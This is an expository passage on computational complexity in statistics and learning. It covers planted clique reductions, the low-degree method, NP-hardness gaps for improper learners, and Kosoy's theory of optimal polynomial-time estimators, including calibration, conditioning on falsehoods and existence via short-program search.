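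With unlimited time, a test can examine every set of k measurements and find the largest variance. This works once θ is of the order of √(k log d / n), and no test can detect much weaker signals. The best fast test replaces the search with a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that computers can solve in polynomial time. It needs θ to be of the order of √(k² log d / n), which is √k times larger, so for a fixed θ it needs k times as many observations. In the gene example, the fast test avoids searching about 10¹³⁵ sets of 50 genes but needs roughly 50 times as many patients.

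Finding the largest sparse variance is NP-hard for arbitrary data, even approximately, but random data might be easier. Berthet and Rigollet therefore relate it to planted clique, a problem about random graphs. The graph has m vertices, and a coin flip determines whether each pair is joined. In the planted version, someone then picks κ vertices and joins all of them to one another, forming a clique. The planted clique problem is to tell whether a given graph had a clique added in this way.

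A graph with m = 10,000 vertices and edges chosen by coin flips almost certainly has no clique much larger than 2 log₂ m, or about 27, so an exhaustive search can detect a larger planted clique. Fast methods are known only for planted cliques of about √m = 100 vertices or more. Counting edges shows where √m comes from. The random graph has about 25 million edges, with a standard deviation of about 3,500. Planting a clique of 300 vertices adds about 22,000 edges, which is easy to detect, but planting one of 30 adds only about 220. The planted clique hypothesis is that no polynomial-time test, even a randomized one, can detect a planted clique whose size grows as mᶜ with c below 1/2.

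Berthet and Rigollet convert a graph with 2m vertices into data as follows.

1. Pick n random vertices to serve as observations and m others to serve as measurements.
2. Enter 1 wherever an edge joins an observation to a measurement, and −1 elsewhere.
3. Add measurements that consist of coin flips until there are d, and shuffle the order.
4. Multiply each observation by a random sign.

Without a planted clique, every entry is a coin flip and the variance is 1 in every direction. If there is a clique, each observation from it has the same sign in all the clique's measurements, which creates extra variance in a direction involving only those measurements. A fast test able to detect θ of the order of √(k^α / n), for some α below 2, would therefore find planted cliques too small for any known fast method. Under the hypothesis, the factor of √k is essentially unavoidable.

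The converted data consist of 1s and −1s, so the bound applies to tests that must work for a broad family of distributions. It doesn't exclude a better fast test for normally distributed data alone. *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components* (2014) proves a similar gap for estimating the direction, under a weaker form of the hypothesis.

Researchers have looked for a fast algorithm for planted clique since the 1990s without success, and they have proved that several standard techniques fail on it. Berthet and Rigollet acknowledge that assuming planted clique is hard is much stronger than assuming that one-way permutations exist (one-way functions that rearrange their inputs). However, the gap that other researchers had derived from one-way permutations was for a synthetic classification problem.

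### Predicting gaps with low-degree polynomials

Reductions like this are hard to find, so researchers often use the low-degree method to predict gaps. It treats the data as a list of variables and asks how well a polynomial of limited degree can separate data with a planted signal from pure noise. The number of edges in a graph has degree 1, because it is a sum of variables that are 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise. The number of triangles has degree 3. The degree-D advantage is the largest value, over all polynomials f of degree at most D, of

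(mean of f with the signal − mean of f without it) / (standard deviation of f without it).

For the edge count in the example with 10,000 vertices, this ratio is about 6 when the clique has 300 vertices and 0.06 when it has 30. If the advantage stays bounded as the problem grows, no polynomial of that degree can reliably separate the two cases.

*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) describes the framework as measuring a task's difficulty by the lowest degree of polynomial that solves it. As a rule of thumb, degrees slightly above log n correspond to polynomial time, and a higher degree D corresponds to a running time of about n^D. The calculation needs only averages of products of up to D variables. For many problems, the framework's predictions match the best known algorithms, and researchers have applied it to planted clique and sparse principal components.

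The method fails for parities without noise. Their advantage is zero up to a degree proportional to n, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins proposed conditions meant to exclude such cases. The data must be independent coin flips when there is no signal, and renumbering the vertices must not change their distribution when there is one. The test must also still work after noise replaces a fixed share of the entries with fresh coin flips. Hopkins conjectured that under these conditions a bounded advantage at degree (log n)^(1+c), for some c > 0, rules out every polynomial-time test. Later work often relied on a strong form of the conjecture, which links every degree D to a running time of about n^D.

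*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted the strong form of the conjecture. Its counterexample hides the values of a random polynomial in a graph whose vertices are then shuffled. The advantage is exactly zero up to a degree close to n, so under the conjecture a test should need nearly exponential time. But a test can try every choice of the roughly log n vertices that carry the key information and run a decoding algorithm for error-correcting codes on each. This takes n^O(log n) steps, more than polynomial but far fewer than predicted.

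*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refutes Hopkins's original version of the conjecture by constructing graphs in which any set of up to about (log n)² edges has exactly the same distribution as coin flips. A test can still recognize these graphs in time proportional to their size. For each of √n vertices, it records as 0s and 1s which edges to about log n fixed vertices are present, and adds products of these entries to the list. In a graph made by coin flips, the lists are almost certainly linearly independent modulo 2. In Mao's graphs, a hidden algebraic structure makes some lists sums of others, which Gaussian elimination detects. The test still works with a little noise because each list depends on so few edges that many lists contain no errors.

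Neither construction gives a fast algorithm for planted clique or sparse principal components, and the reduction between those two problems doesn't use the low-degree method. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture would have to exclude algebraic structure that a fast test can still detect after noise is added, but how to state such a condition is an open problem.

The low-degree method also fails on problems other than specially constructed graphs. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) gives a fast, noise-tolerant algorithm for a special case of a well-studied problem that the method predicts to be hard. The task is roughly to detect that many, but not all, of the data points lie in a common subspace. Hopkins's conjecture does not cover this task because the data without the signal are not independent. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026)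 describes noisy systems of sparse parity equations that a polynomial-time algorithm solves, although the method predicts that solving them takes exponential time. These systems also fall outside the conjecture because they lack the symmetry it requires.

*Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) also gives a positive result for distributions that stay the same under any reordering of the entries, not just a renumbering of the vertices. For these distributions, a vanishing advantage up to a high enough degree rules out every noise-tolerant test, slow or fast, so such problems have no computational gap to predict.

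Buhai and colleagues refuted the low-degree conjecture but still accept a vanishing advantage as evidence of hardness. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) notes their refutation and continues to use the conjecture as a heuristic. Relying on low-degree evidence seems reasonable for problems such as planted clique, where many other methods have also failed. For a new problem with algebraic structure, a low-degree bound alone is now weak evidence of hardness.

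### Gaps from NP-hardness

Hardness results for proper learners often need only an assumption like P ≠ NP, but those for improper learners have relied on stronger assumptions about average-case hardness (*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, 2025). In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) derive a computational-statistical gap for improper learners from NP-hardness.

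The construction uses satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment makes a logical formula true. Each formula φ with n variables defines one rule to learn. An input consists of a formula and a position i. If the input's formula is φ, the label is bit i of an encoded solution to φ. For any other formula, the label is 0. If φ has no solution, the label is always 0. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so anyone who knows most of the bits can recover the whole solution.

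A slow learner needs about 1/ε examples. The first example labeled 1 reveals φ, and the learner can then find the solution by exhaustive search. If it never sees a 1, it can safely answer 0 every time. A fast learner can memorize the labels it sees, which takes about n/ε examples. The class has VC dimension 1, the smallest value for any class with more than one rule.

Suppose a fast learner needed only m examples. To solve a formula φ, one could generate m inputs that contain φ and run the learner on each of the 2ᵐ possible labelings, which is a polynomial number if m is proportional to log n. If φ has a solution, one labeling is correct, and the learner's answer for it probably agrees with most of the encoded solution. Decoding that answer gives an assignment that is easy to check. So unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner can learn from O(log n) examples. If satisfiability takes exponential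 time even for randomized algorithms, a stronger but common assumption, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to n.

The argument applies to improper learners because it uses only the learner's predictions, not the form of its rule. Blanc and colleagues also prove that RP equals NP exactly when polynomial-time learners can learn every class in a very broad family from a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension. So if RP ≠ NP, some class in the family needs more examples than that to be learned in polynomial time. The family includes almost all the classes that theorists commonly study. Blanc and colleagues describe their trade-off as the first in any field based on NP-hardness, but *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) cites a 2014 bound for sparse linear regression that is also based on NP-hardness.

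Blanc and colleagues constructed their class only for the proof, so the result adds little to the evidence for a gap in sparse principal components or halfspaces. They leave open whether their technique extends to classes with long-conjectured gaps, such as decision lists (chains of if-then-else rules). The result also doesn't show that any class is hard to learn from unlimited data. Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed in 2008 that standard reductions from NP-hard problems cannot prove such hardness for improper learners unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Blanc and colleagues avoid that obstacle because their reduction works only for learners with few examples, since with many more there would be too many labels to guess.

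## Optimal polynomial-time estimators: definition and likeness to probability

If noisy parities are as hard to learn as they seem, a fast learner can do no better than answer 1/2 for every new label, even when its data determine the secret subset. It is natural to say the label has probability 1/2 for such a learner. Kosoy accordingly defines the probability of an answer as whatever the best polynomial-time estimator returns. Calling these estimates probabilities is justified only if they behave like probabilities, so much of the theory consists of theorems comparing the two. Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the journal version in 2020.

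### A model with twelve numbers

Pick a whole number x from 1 to 12 at random and ask whether it is prime. Let f(x) be 1 for the five primes (2, 3, 5, 7 and 11) and 0 for the rest. An estimator that receives only the parity of x has two answers to choose, one for odd numbers and one for even numbers. Four of the six odd numbers are prime, but only one of the six even numbers is, so the best answers are 2/3 and 1/6. Their average squared error is

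½ × (2/3 × 1/3) + ½ × (1/6 × 5/6) = 13/72 ≈ 0.18.

An estimator that receives nothing can do no better than answer 5/12 every time, with an error of 35/144, or about 0.24.

As in the die example, the best answers are conditional expectations, and they depend on how often each question comes up. For a random number from 1 to 100, the best answers would be 0.48 and 0.02.

Kosoy's definition replaces the restriction to parity with a limit on running time.

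### The definition

A distributional estimation problem consists of a bounded function f, which gives the true answer to each question, and a family of probability distributions over the questions, one for each value of a size parameter k. A question is any string of bits.

An estimator P receives k and a question x, and returns a number after at most polynomially many steps in k. Its outputs must stay within fixed bounds. P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time estimator Q, there is a small function ε such that for all k

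E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

The averages are over the questions of size k and over any random bits that the algorithms use.

Kosoy makes this definition adjustable by using growth spaces to set how many random bits and how much advice an algorithm may have, and fall spaces to set which errors count as small.

A growth space is a set of functions of k that limit a resource. For advice, it might contain only the zero function (no advice), or all constants, all multiples of log k, or all polynomials. If two amounts are allowed, so is their sum, which lets one algorithm call another as a subroutine. Any smaller amount is allowed too, and no amount may exceed a polynomial. An algorithm must also compute how many random bits to read, using only k and its advice. Without this rule, the number of bits could carry extra advice.

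A fall space is a set of error functions considered small enough to ignore. One example is the set of negligible functions, and a more lenient one is the set of functions below some constant multiple of 1/(k + 1). The sum of functions in a fall space must also be in the space, because the proofs add errors together. The space must also contain 2^(−h(k)) for some polynomial h, to allow for rounding errors. For example, an algorithm that flips a fixed number of fair coins cannot produce a probability of exactly 1/3.

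It is often useful to have two parameters, one for the size of the question and one for the time available.

Complexity theorists call a fast algorithm that is right on nearly all questions a heuristic algorithm. Kosoy calls the corresponding estimator perfect, meaning that its squared error is small. If a problem has a perfect estimator, every optimal estimator for it is also perfect. Otherwise, an optimal estimator can have a large error, as long as no other fast estimator has a noticeably smaller one.

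The function ε may differ for each competitor Q. Some of the proofs compare P with a whole group of competitors at once. A single ε works for the whole group if its members use finitely many programs under common resource limits, because one estimator with a little advice can imitate the best member at each k, and P has to match that estimator.

### Errors that no fast test can find

In a least-squares problem, we can treat each function of x as a vector and the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between them. In the twelve-number model, the rules that depend only on parity form a plane, and the best rule is the point on that plane closest to f. The line from that point to f meets the plane at a right angle.

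The right angle means that the best rule's errors add up to zero within each parity. Among the odd numbers, the error P − f is −1/3 four times and 2/3 twice. Among the even numbers, it is −5/6 once and 1/6 five times. Pythagoras's theorem also holds, since the constant 5/12 differs from the best rule by 1/4 for every x, and 35/144 = 13/72 + (1/4)².

Polynomial-time algorithms don't form an exact plane, but the right angle has a counterpart. Kosoy considers tests, which are polynomial-time algorithms S that receive the question and the estimate and return a bounded number. P satisfies the orthogonality condition if, for every such test, the correlation

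E[(P(x) − f(x)) × S(x, P(x))]

is small. Kosoy compares this to a game against an opponent who looks at each estimate and predicts whether it is too high or too low. If S returns +1 for "too high" and −1 for "too low", a clearly positive correlation means that the opponent wins. The constant 5/12 loses this game in the twelve-number model. It is too low for odd numbers and too high for even ones, so a test that returns −1 for odd and +1 for even has a correlation of 1/4.

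Any estimator that satisfies the orthogonality condition is optimal. To compare it with a competitor Q, write Q − f as (P − f) + (Q − P) and expand the square:

E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(P − f)(Q − P)].

Both estimators are fast, so Q − P is a fast test and 2E[(P − f)(Q − P)] is small. Since E[(Q − P)²] cannot be negative, the error of Q is at least the error of P minus a small amount. This direction needs no advice, and the permitted error stays in the same fall space.

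The converse is more expensive. Suppose that some test S, with values between −1 and 1, has a correlation c with the error of P. Subtracting a multiple tS from P gives a new estimator, with error

E[(P − tS − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2tc + t²E[S²].

At t = c, this is at least c² lower than the error of P. In the twelve-number model, c is 1/4, and subtracting S/4 from 5/12 gives the best answers, 2/3 for odd numbers and 1/6 for even ones. If P is optimal, the improvement is at most ε, so c² ≤ ε and |c| ≤ √ε.

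The square root doesn't matter if "small" means negligible, because the square root of a negligible function is also negligible. It matters for more lenient fall spaces. For example, if P is optimal up to 1/k, the correlations are bounded only by 1/√k, which at k = 10,000 is 1/100 instead of 1/10,000.

The improved estimator also needs the value of t. The correlation c can change with k in a way that no fast algorithm can compute, so Kosoy supplies t as advice. To keep the advice short, she uses only values of the form ±2⁻ᵐ. One of these always lies between c/2 and c, which is close enough to achieve at least three quarters of the improvement. For correlations down to about a millionth, m runs from 0 to 20, so m takes five bits and the sign takes one. In general, the number of bits grows only as log log(1/ζ), where ζ is the smallest correlation that matters.

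### A determined answer with probability 1/2

For the hard-core bit, the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator but not a perfect one. As before, the question consists of g(x) and r, and the answer is the hard-core bit b. Here x and r are random k-bit strings, and g is a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same output. Kosoy proves that 1/2 is optimal by showing that any better estimator could be used to guess b successfully.

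1. Suppose that Q has a squared error of at most 1/4 − δ.
2. Run Q, and guess that b = 1 with probability equal to its output (after moving any output outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end).
3. The guess is wrong with probability E|Q − b|, which is at most the square root of the squared error, √(1/4 − δ).
4. This is at most 1/2 − δ, so the guess is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ.

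For example, a squared error of 0.24 would yield a guesser that is right at least 51% of the time. The definition of a hard-core bit implies that δ must be negligible.

Kosoy describes optimal estimators as complementary to pseudorandomness. A pseudorandom process is deterministic, but its output looks random to any fast algorithm. An optimal estimator computes the averages of this apparent randomness. The same argument works for competitors with polynomially long advice if g is hard to invert even with such advice.

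### Reweighting and calibration

An estimator P that is optimal for one mix of questions remains optimal when the mix changes, if a fast algorithm could make the change. Suppose a bounded polynomial-time algorithm W gives each question a weight of zero or more, and each question now comes up in proportion to its old frequency times its weight. Kosoy proves that P is still optimal, but with the permitted error ε divided by the average weight. For example, keeping one question in a hundred and discarding the rest makes the permitted error a hundred times larger.

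The proof uses mixtures of P and a competitor Q. For any threshold t, the mixture uses Q on questions with weight at least t and P on the rest. This mixture is fast, so it cannot do noticeably better than P. It differs from P only on the high-weight questions, so Q cannot do noticeably better than P on those questions. Averaging this comparison over all thresholds gives each question its proper weight. The mixture needs t as advice, and Kosoy's theorem assumes enough advice to specify t to within the permitted error. If every weight is 0 or 1, one mixture is enough and it needs no advice.

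The restriction to fast weights is essential. Keeping only the questions whose hard-core bit is 1 would change the best estimate from 1/2 to 1, but no fast algorithm can select those questions from g(x) and r.

Calibration follows by a similar argument. Let α be the share of questions for which P returns a number between 0.7 and 0.8. If these estimates were too low by b on average, raising them all by b would reduce the overall squared error by αb². The improvement can't exceed about ε, so b is at most about √(ε/α), and the true frequency in the group lies between 0.7 and 0.8, give or take that amount. If ε is one in a million, the estimates in a group containing a tenth of the questions are off by at most about 0.003 on average. The bound rises to 0.1 for a group with a ten-thousandth of the questions, and to 1 for a group with a millionth, which is useless because probabilities can't differ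 by more than 1 anyway. Kosoy finds this unsurprising, since no one expects calibration to hold in small samples.

This theorem also uses advice, because the corrected estimator needs the value of b. An estimator that satisfies the orthogonality condition doesn't need advice, because applying the condition to the test that returns 1 inside the group and 0 outside shows directly that b is at most ε/α.

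An optimal estimator must be calibrated on any group of questions that a fast algorithm can pick out, not only on groups defined by the estimates. Machine learning researchers later studied this stronger property under the name multicalibration. In the number plate example, an optimal estimator would have to be calibrated on numbers that end in 7, on palindromes, and on numbers whose digits add up to 40.

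### Sums, conditions and products

The algebraic rules of probability also carry over, but Kosoy proves them for estimators that satisfy the orthogonality condition. To apply them to an estimator known only to be optimal, one first has to accept the square-root loss and the advice.

If two events can't both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities. The estimates add in the same way, because the error of P₁ + P₂ is the sum of the errors of P₁ and P₂, and if no fast test correlates with either error, none correlates with the sum. In the twelve-number model, the perfect squares are 1, 4 and 9, so the estimates for "x is a square" are 1/3 for odd numbers and 1/6 for even ones. No square is prime, so we can add these to the estimates for "x is prime" to estimate "x is prime or a square". The sums are 1 for odd numbers and 1/3 for even ones, which match the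 actual counts of six out of six and two out of six.

Conditional probability has two natural counterparts, depending on how one treats a condition L. One approach restricts the distribution to the questions that satisfy L and looks for an optimal estimator there. The other keeps the whole distribution and divides an estimate for "f and L" by an estimate for L, as in the textbook formula

Pr(A given B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B).

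In ordinary probability theory, the formula for conditional probability is usually a definition. Here it needs a proof, because an optimal estimator for the distribution restricted to L is defined separately. Kosoy shows that dividing the optimal estimate for "f and L" by the one for L gives an optimal estimate on the restricted distribution. She also shows that multiplying an optimal conditional estimate by the estimate for L gives an optimal estimate for "f and L".

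Four of the six odd numbers satisfy the condition "x is greater than 3", and three of those four (5, 7 and 11) are prime, so the model's quotient for odd numbers is (3/6)/(4/6) = 3/4. Counting the primes among the odd numbers above 3 gives the same result. For even numbers the quotient is 0, since the only even prime, 2, is not greater than 3.

The quotient can be too large where the estimate for L is close to zero, so Kosoy caps it at a bound on the true answers. The permitted error also grows in inverse proportion to the probability of L. If one question in a thousand satisfies L, an error of one in a million becomes one in a thousand. The theorem gives no guarantee when the probability of L shrinks as fast as ε.

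The product rule for independent events was the hardest to carry over, and Kosoy counts it among her central results. Events that are far from independent in the ordinary sense can be independent for a fast algorithm, because one may contain information about the other that the algorithm cannot extract. Kosoy doesn't define this kind of independence in general. She proves the rule for one situation in which it is plausible:

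- the answer f₁ depends only on a part y of the question x, and a fast algorithm can find y;
- given y, a fast algorithm can generate random questions with the same y, together with their f₂ answers.

Under these conditions, learning f₂(x) gives a fast algorithm no new information about f₁, because anyone who has y can already produce equivalent information. The theorem is that P₁(y) × P₂(x) is then an optimal estimate for f₁ × f₂.

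To prove it, split the error of the product:

P₁P₂ − f₁f₂ = P₁(P₂ − f₂) + (P₁ − f₁)f₂.

We multiply both sides by a fast test S and take the average. The contribution of P₁(P₂ − f₂) is small because P₁ × S is a fast test and P₂ satisfies the orthogonality condition. The same argument doesn't work for (P₁ − f₁)f₂, because f₂ may be hard to compute, in which case f₂ × S is not a fast test. But replacing x and f₂(x) with a generated question and its answer changes the average by only a small error. Everything that multiplies P₁ − f₁ is then fast to compute, so this contribution is small too.

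The generated answers only have to be right on average. If the algorithm may use long random advice, this requirement is very weak, because the advice can contain a sample question with its answer.

Two separate hard-core questions are a simple example. The theorem applies because we can easily generate each question with its answer by choosing x and r first, then computing g(x) and the bit. The optimal estimate for both bits being 1 is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The expression b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂ is 1 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise, so the sum rule gives that event an estimate of 1/2 + 1/2 − 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. Kosoy suggests a similar interpretation of Yao's XOR lemma, a standard theorem on how hard it is to predict the parity of several hard-to-predict bits.

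### How far the estimates are unique

We can only speak of "the" probability of an answer if different optimal estimators agree. Suppose that P and Q both satisfy the orthogonality condition for the same problem, and that the length of the questions is at most polynomial in k. The difference P − Q is a fast test, so it has almost no correlation with the error of either estimator:

E[(P − f)(P − Q)] ≈ 0 and E[(Q − f)(P − Q)] ≈ 0.

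Subtracting one from the other gives E[(P − Q)²] ≈ 0. Kosoy concludes that the estimates are unique up to a difference that is small on average.

P and Q can still differ widely on a few questions. If their average squared difference is one millionth, they can be more than 0.1 apart on at most one question in 10,000. The theory therefore fixes the estimates for nearly all questions, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular question is among them.

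### Conditioning on something false

Conditional estimates are optimal only for questions that satisfy the condition, so two optimal estimators could agree on all of those questions and return completely different numbers elsewhere. This is a further problem because people often want to know what would follow from a false supposition. Classical logic is no help when the supposition is mathematically false, because a contradiction implies every statement.

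Kosoy proves that estimates conditional on L are stable even where L is false, if it is hard enough to tell that L is false. Suppose an estimator R for L satisfies the orthogonality condition and never falls below some fixed fraction of L's overall probability. Then any two conditional estimators P and Q that satisfy the conditional version of orthogonality agree on average over all questions, including those where L is false.

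The proof uses (P − Q)² as the test, which is almost uncorrelated with the error of R. The average of R × (P − Q)² therefore nearly equals the average of (P − Q)² with every question outside L counted as zero. By the uniqueness theorem, P and Q agree on L, so both averages are small. Since R is never close to zero, (P − Q)² must also be small on average. If R can fall to a hundredth of L's overall probability, the bound on the disagreement becomes a hundred times weaker.

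For example, suppose a hard-core question comes with two random numbers u and v between 0 and 1, and the answer is a prize equal to u if the hidden bit is 1 and v if it is 0. The condition is that the bit is 1, and it counts as 1 when true and 0 when false. The estimate for the condition is 1/2 on every question, and the estimate for the condition times the prize is u/2. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives u for every question, including those where the bit is 0 and the prize is v. By the theorem, every optimal conditional estimator gives nearly the same answer on average. In general, if a fast algorithm computes f correctly whenever L holds, the quotient approximately reproduces the algorithm's output even where L is false.

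Whether a supposition makes sense therefore depends on the time available. MIRI's informal version of the rule is that one can condition on a falsehood only while one lacks the computing resources to find out that it is false. A person who has had time to divide 7614829 only by 2, 3 and 5 can ask what would follow if it were prime, but not after dividing it by 271, which is a factor. Nobody can usefully ask what would follow if it were even, because the last digit shows at once that it is odd.

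The main motive for this result comes from decision theory. An agent that chooses by running a known program may want to compare the results of its possible actions, but the program's output is a mathematical fact, so every supposition about which action the agent takes is false except one. MIRI suggests that optimal estimators could help to formalize such comparisons. A similar stability theorem appears in *logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes*, for a version of the estimators with two size parameters.

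Even stable conditional estimates can be a poor guide to action, because they reflect every correlation in the distribution, whatever its cause. If questions with a bit of 1 in the example also came with an extra bonus with an unrelated cause, the conditional estimate would include the bonus, even though setting the bit to 1 would not produce it.

### Where the likeness ends

In ordinary probability theory, an event of probability 1 fails with probability 0, but an optimal estimate of 1 carries no such guarantee. For example, an estimator for the hard-core question above could answer 1/2 unless the first half of r is all zeros, in which case it answers 1. This happens with probability about 2^(−k/2), which is negligible, so the estimator is still optimal even though about half of its answers of 1 are wrong. Kosoy acknowledges this problem, which arises because squared error penalizes false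 certainty only mildly.

Other basic properties can fail on a few questions. An estimate can be negative or greater than 1, and the estimate for "A and B" can exceed the estimate for A. Moving such estimates to the nearest permissible value fixes both problems and preserves optimality. The sum rule holds for any fixed number of events, but it may not hold for a number that grows with k, because the small errors could add up to a large one.

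The most serious limitation is that the definition is asymptotic. An optimal estimator remains optimal even if its outputs are replaced with nonsense for every k up to a million. So the theory has no consequences for seven-digit number plates, only for a method that continues to work as the numbers get longer. It also doesn't determine how large k must be before an optimal estimator overtakes a particular competitor, since ε can be different for each competitor.

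All of these theorems also assume that the estimator is optimal. Kosoy expects explicit examples to be hard to find in general, because proving that an estimator is optimal requires proving that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better.

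## When an optimal polynomial-time estimator exists

Kosoy proves two existence theorems for optimal estimators. Both proofs compare programs rather than analyze the problem, and neither requires knowing what the optimal estimator answers. One theorem covers every problem but relies on advice. The other uses sample questions instead of advice, so it needs a fast way to generate questions together with their answers.

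Both theorems use two parameters. J measures the size of the question, and k is a time budget that can grow while J stays fixed. For number plates, J would be the number of digits, and k would limit the number of trial division steps. An estimator must finish in time polynomial in J and k.

### The best short program as advice

The advice for questions of size J and a limit of k steps is the code of one program, chosen from all programs of at most log₂ k bits. If k is 2²⁰, or about a million, there are 2,097,151 such programs. The chosen program is the one with the smallest average squared error when each is run for k steps on the questions of size J. The estimator runs that program on the question it receives.

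Kosoy proves that this estimator is optimal among all polynomial-time estimators with logarithmic advice, for any distribution of questions and any bounded function, even an uncomputable one.

She calls the construction "rather trivial". It is of little use to an engineer because choosing the advice requires knowing each program's error, which generally means already knowing the true answers.

### What the error condition permits

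The harder part of the proof deals with competitors that run for more than k steps. A competitor Q with budget k might take k³ steps, which is still polynomial. The estimator runs its chosen program for only k steps, so it isn't guaranteed to match Q until its own budget reaches about k³. At budget k, its error could be much larger than Q's.

Kosoy therefore chooses an error condition under which such differences count as small. Suppose the estimator's error lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with the budget. As the budget increases through 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, the drops in error add up to at most 1, so at most ten of them can be as large as 0.1. The same reasoning works for any other fixed power, so at most scales polynomially more time reduces the error only slightly.

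The formal condition gives each squaring of the budget about the same weight. An error ε(J, k) counts as small if, for some constant M and polynomial p, every J satisfies

Σ ε(J, k) / (k log k) ≤ M log log p(J),

where the sum runs over all k from 2 upward and the logarithms are to base 2. The weights 1/(k log k) between any large budget and its square add up to about 0.48. For a fixed J, an error that falls as 1/log k meets the condition, but one that falls as 1/log log k is too slow.

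This standard is lenient. An estimator could meet it and still give useless answers whenever k is a power of 2, because those budgets have a total weight of only 0.69. It could also give useless answers at every budget between a million and a trillion.

The right-hand side also grows with J, which allows useless answers until the budget is quasi-polynomial in J. A quasi-polynomial budget is at most 2^((log J)^c) steps for some constant c. With J = 1,000 and c = 2, this is about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹ for J³. Because of this allowance, any problem solvable in quasi-polynomial time has a perfect estimator under this condition, as Kosoy proves.

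The theory therefore treats some apparently hard questions as fully certain. One example is whether a random graph with m vertices contains a planted clique of more than 3 log₂ m vertices. Even if no polynomial-time test can settle this, the answer counts as certain because searching all sets of 3 log₂ m vertices takes only quasi-polynomial time. The hard-core bit remains uncertain only if inverting the one-way function takes more than quasi-polynomial time.

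### Learning the best program from samples

The estimator uses the advice only to identify a good program, and it can do this without advice if it has enough questions with known answers. Kosoy calls a problem samplable if a fast algorithm, the sampler, can generate pairs consisting of a question and an estimate of its answer. The sampler must produce questions with approximately the right frequencies, and its estimates must be approximately unbiased, so that for a typical question they average out to the true answer.

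Kosoy compares the sampler to an examiner who knows the answers to questions that the examinee can't easily solve, even though neither has much computing power. The examiner can produce such questions by working backwards, for example by multiplying two random primes and asking for a digit of the smaller one. Hard-core questions are samplable in the same way.

For answers between 0 and 1, let l be log₂ k, rounded down. The estimator handles a new question as follows.

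1. Generate 2l² sample questions with estimated answers.
2. Run every program of at most l bits on each sample question for k steps.
3. For each program, average the squared differences between its outputs and the estimated answers.
4. Choose the program with the lowest average and run it on the new question.

There are about 2k programs, so the program runs take roughly 4k²l² steps in total, which is polynomial in k.

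The estimated answers can be very noisy without favoring the wrong program. If h is a program's output, t is the sampler's estimate and f is the true answer, then

E[(h − t)²] = E[(h − f)²] + E[(f − t)²],

because the errors of an unbiased estimate cancel out on average. The last term is the same for every program, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Suppose that the true answer to a question is 0.3, and the sampler returns 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. A program that answers 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.21 against these estimates, and one that answers 0.5 has 0.25. The difference is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 by which the worse program misses the truth.

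This is agnostic learning with short programs as the rules. The class of short programs is small enough to search exhaustively in polynomial time, whereas the difficulty with DNF formulas was searching an enormous class for a rule that fits.

The class also grows with k, so it eventually includes every program, including those with advice of logarithmic length written into their code. The estimator therefore matches competitors that use logarithmic advice, even if that advice is uncomputable, while the estimator itself needs only the advice that the sampler uses.

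Empirical risk minimization, which chooses the rule with the least error on a sample, is not always the best way to learn. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) describes classes of rules on which this method's error can fall arbitrarily slowly, although another algorithm's error falls exponentially with the number of examples. Kosoy avoids this problem because her class is finite at each budget.

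### The size of the guarantee

At k = 2²⁰, the estimator tries its two million programs on 800 samples, which can take about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ steps. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that sample averages are unlikely to differ from the true averages by more than 1/√l. Sampling error might make the chosen program look better than it is by that amount and the best program look worse by the same amount. The chosen program's error can therefore exceed the best one's by up to 2/√l, plus small terms for an unlucky sample and an imperfect sampler.

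For l = 20, 2/√l is about 0.45. Always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 0.25, so the guarantee is useless at this budget. Reducing 2/√l to 0.01 requires l = 40,000 and a budget of about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 12,000 digits. The term still meets the error condition because the sum of 1/√(log k), weighted by 1/(k log k), converges.

These figures come from the proof, and the estimator's actual loss could be much smaller. For the hard-core bit, suppose all two million programs guess independently at random. The luckiest would be right on about 59% of the 800 samples. If that program answered 0.59 and 0.41 instead of 1 and 0, its error on the samples would be about 0.242, so it would look better than the constant 1/2, whose error is 0.25. On new questions its error would be about 0.258, only 0.008 worse than the constant's.

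More samples would also improve the guarantee. By the same inequality, about 400,000 samples are enough to come within 0.01 of the best 20-bit program with 99% confidence, not counting any error from the sampler. A polynomial-time estimator can generate that many if it has enough random bits.

Program length is a more serious obstacle. Twenty bits are less than three typed characters, and hardly any useful program is that short. The estimator tries a 1,000-bit program, which is 125 characters long, only when its budget reaches about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. It is optimal in the limit because it eventually tries every program, but this also makes it far too slow to use in practice.

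### Levin's universal search

Kosoy describes her estimator as a variation on universal search, a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check. As *The New AI* describes it, universal search sets a time limit T and gives each program a share of T in proportion to its prior probability, typically 2 to the power of minus its length. It then checks whatever the programs produce. If none has found a solution, it doubles T and starts again.

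If some 50-bit program finds and checks a solution in t steps, universal search finds one in 2⁵⁰ × t steps, up to a small factor. The factor 2⁵⁰ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so universal search is asymptotically as fast as the best program. But *The New AI* warns that such constants can make it infeasible in practice.

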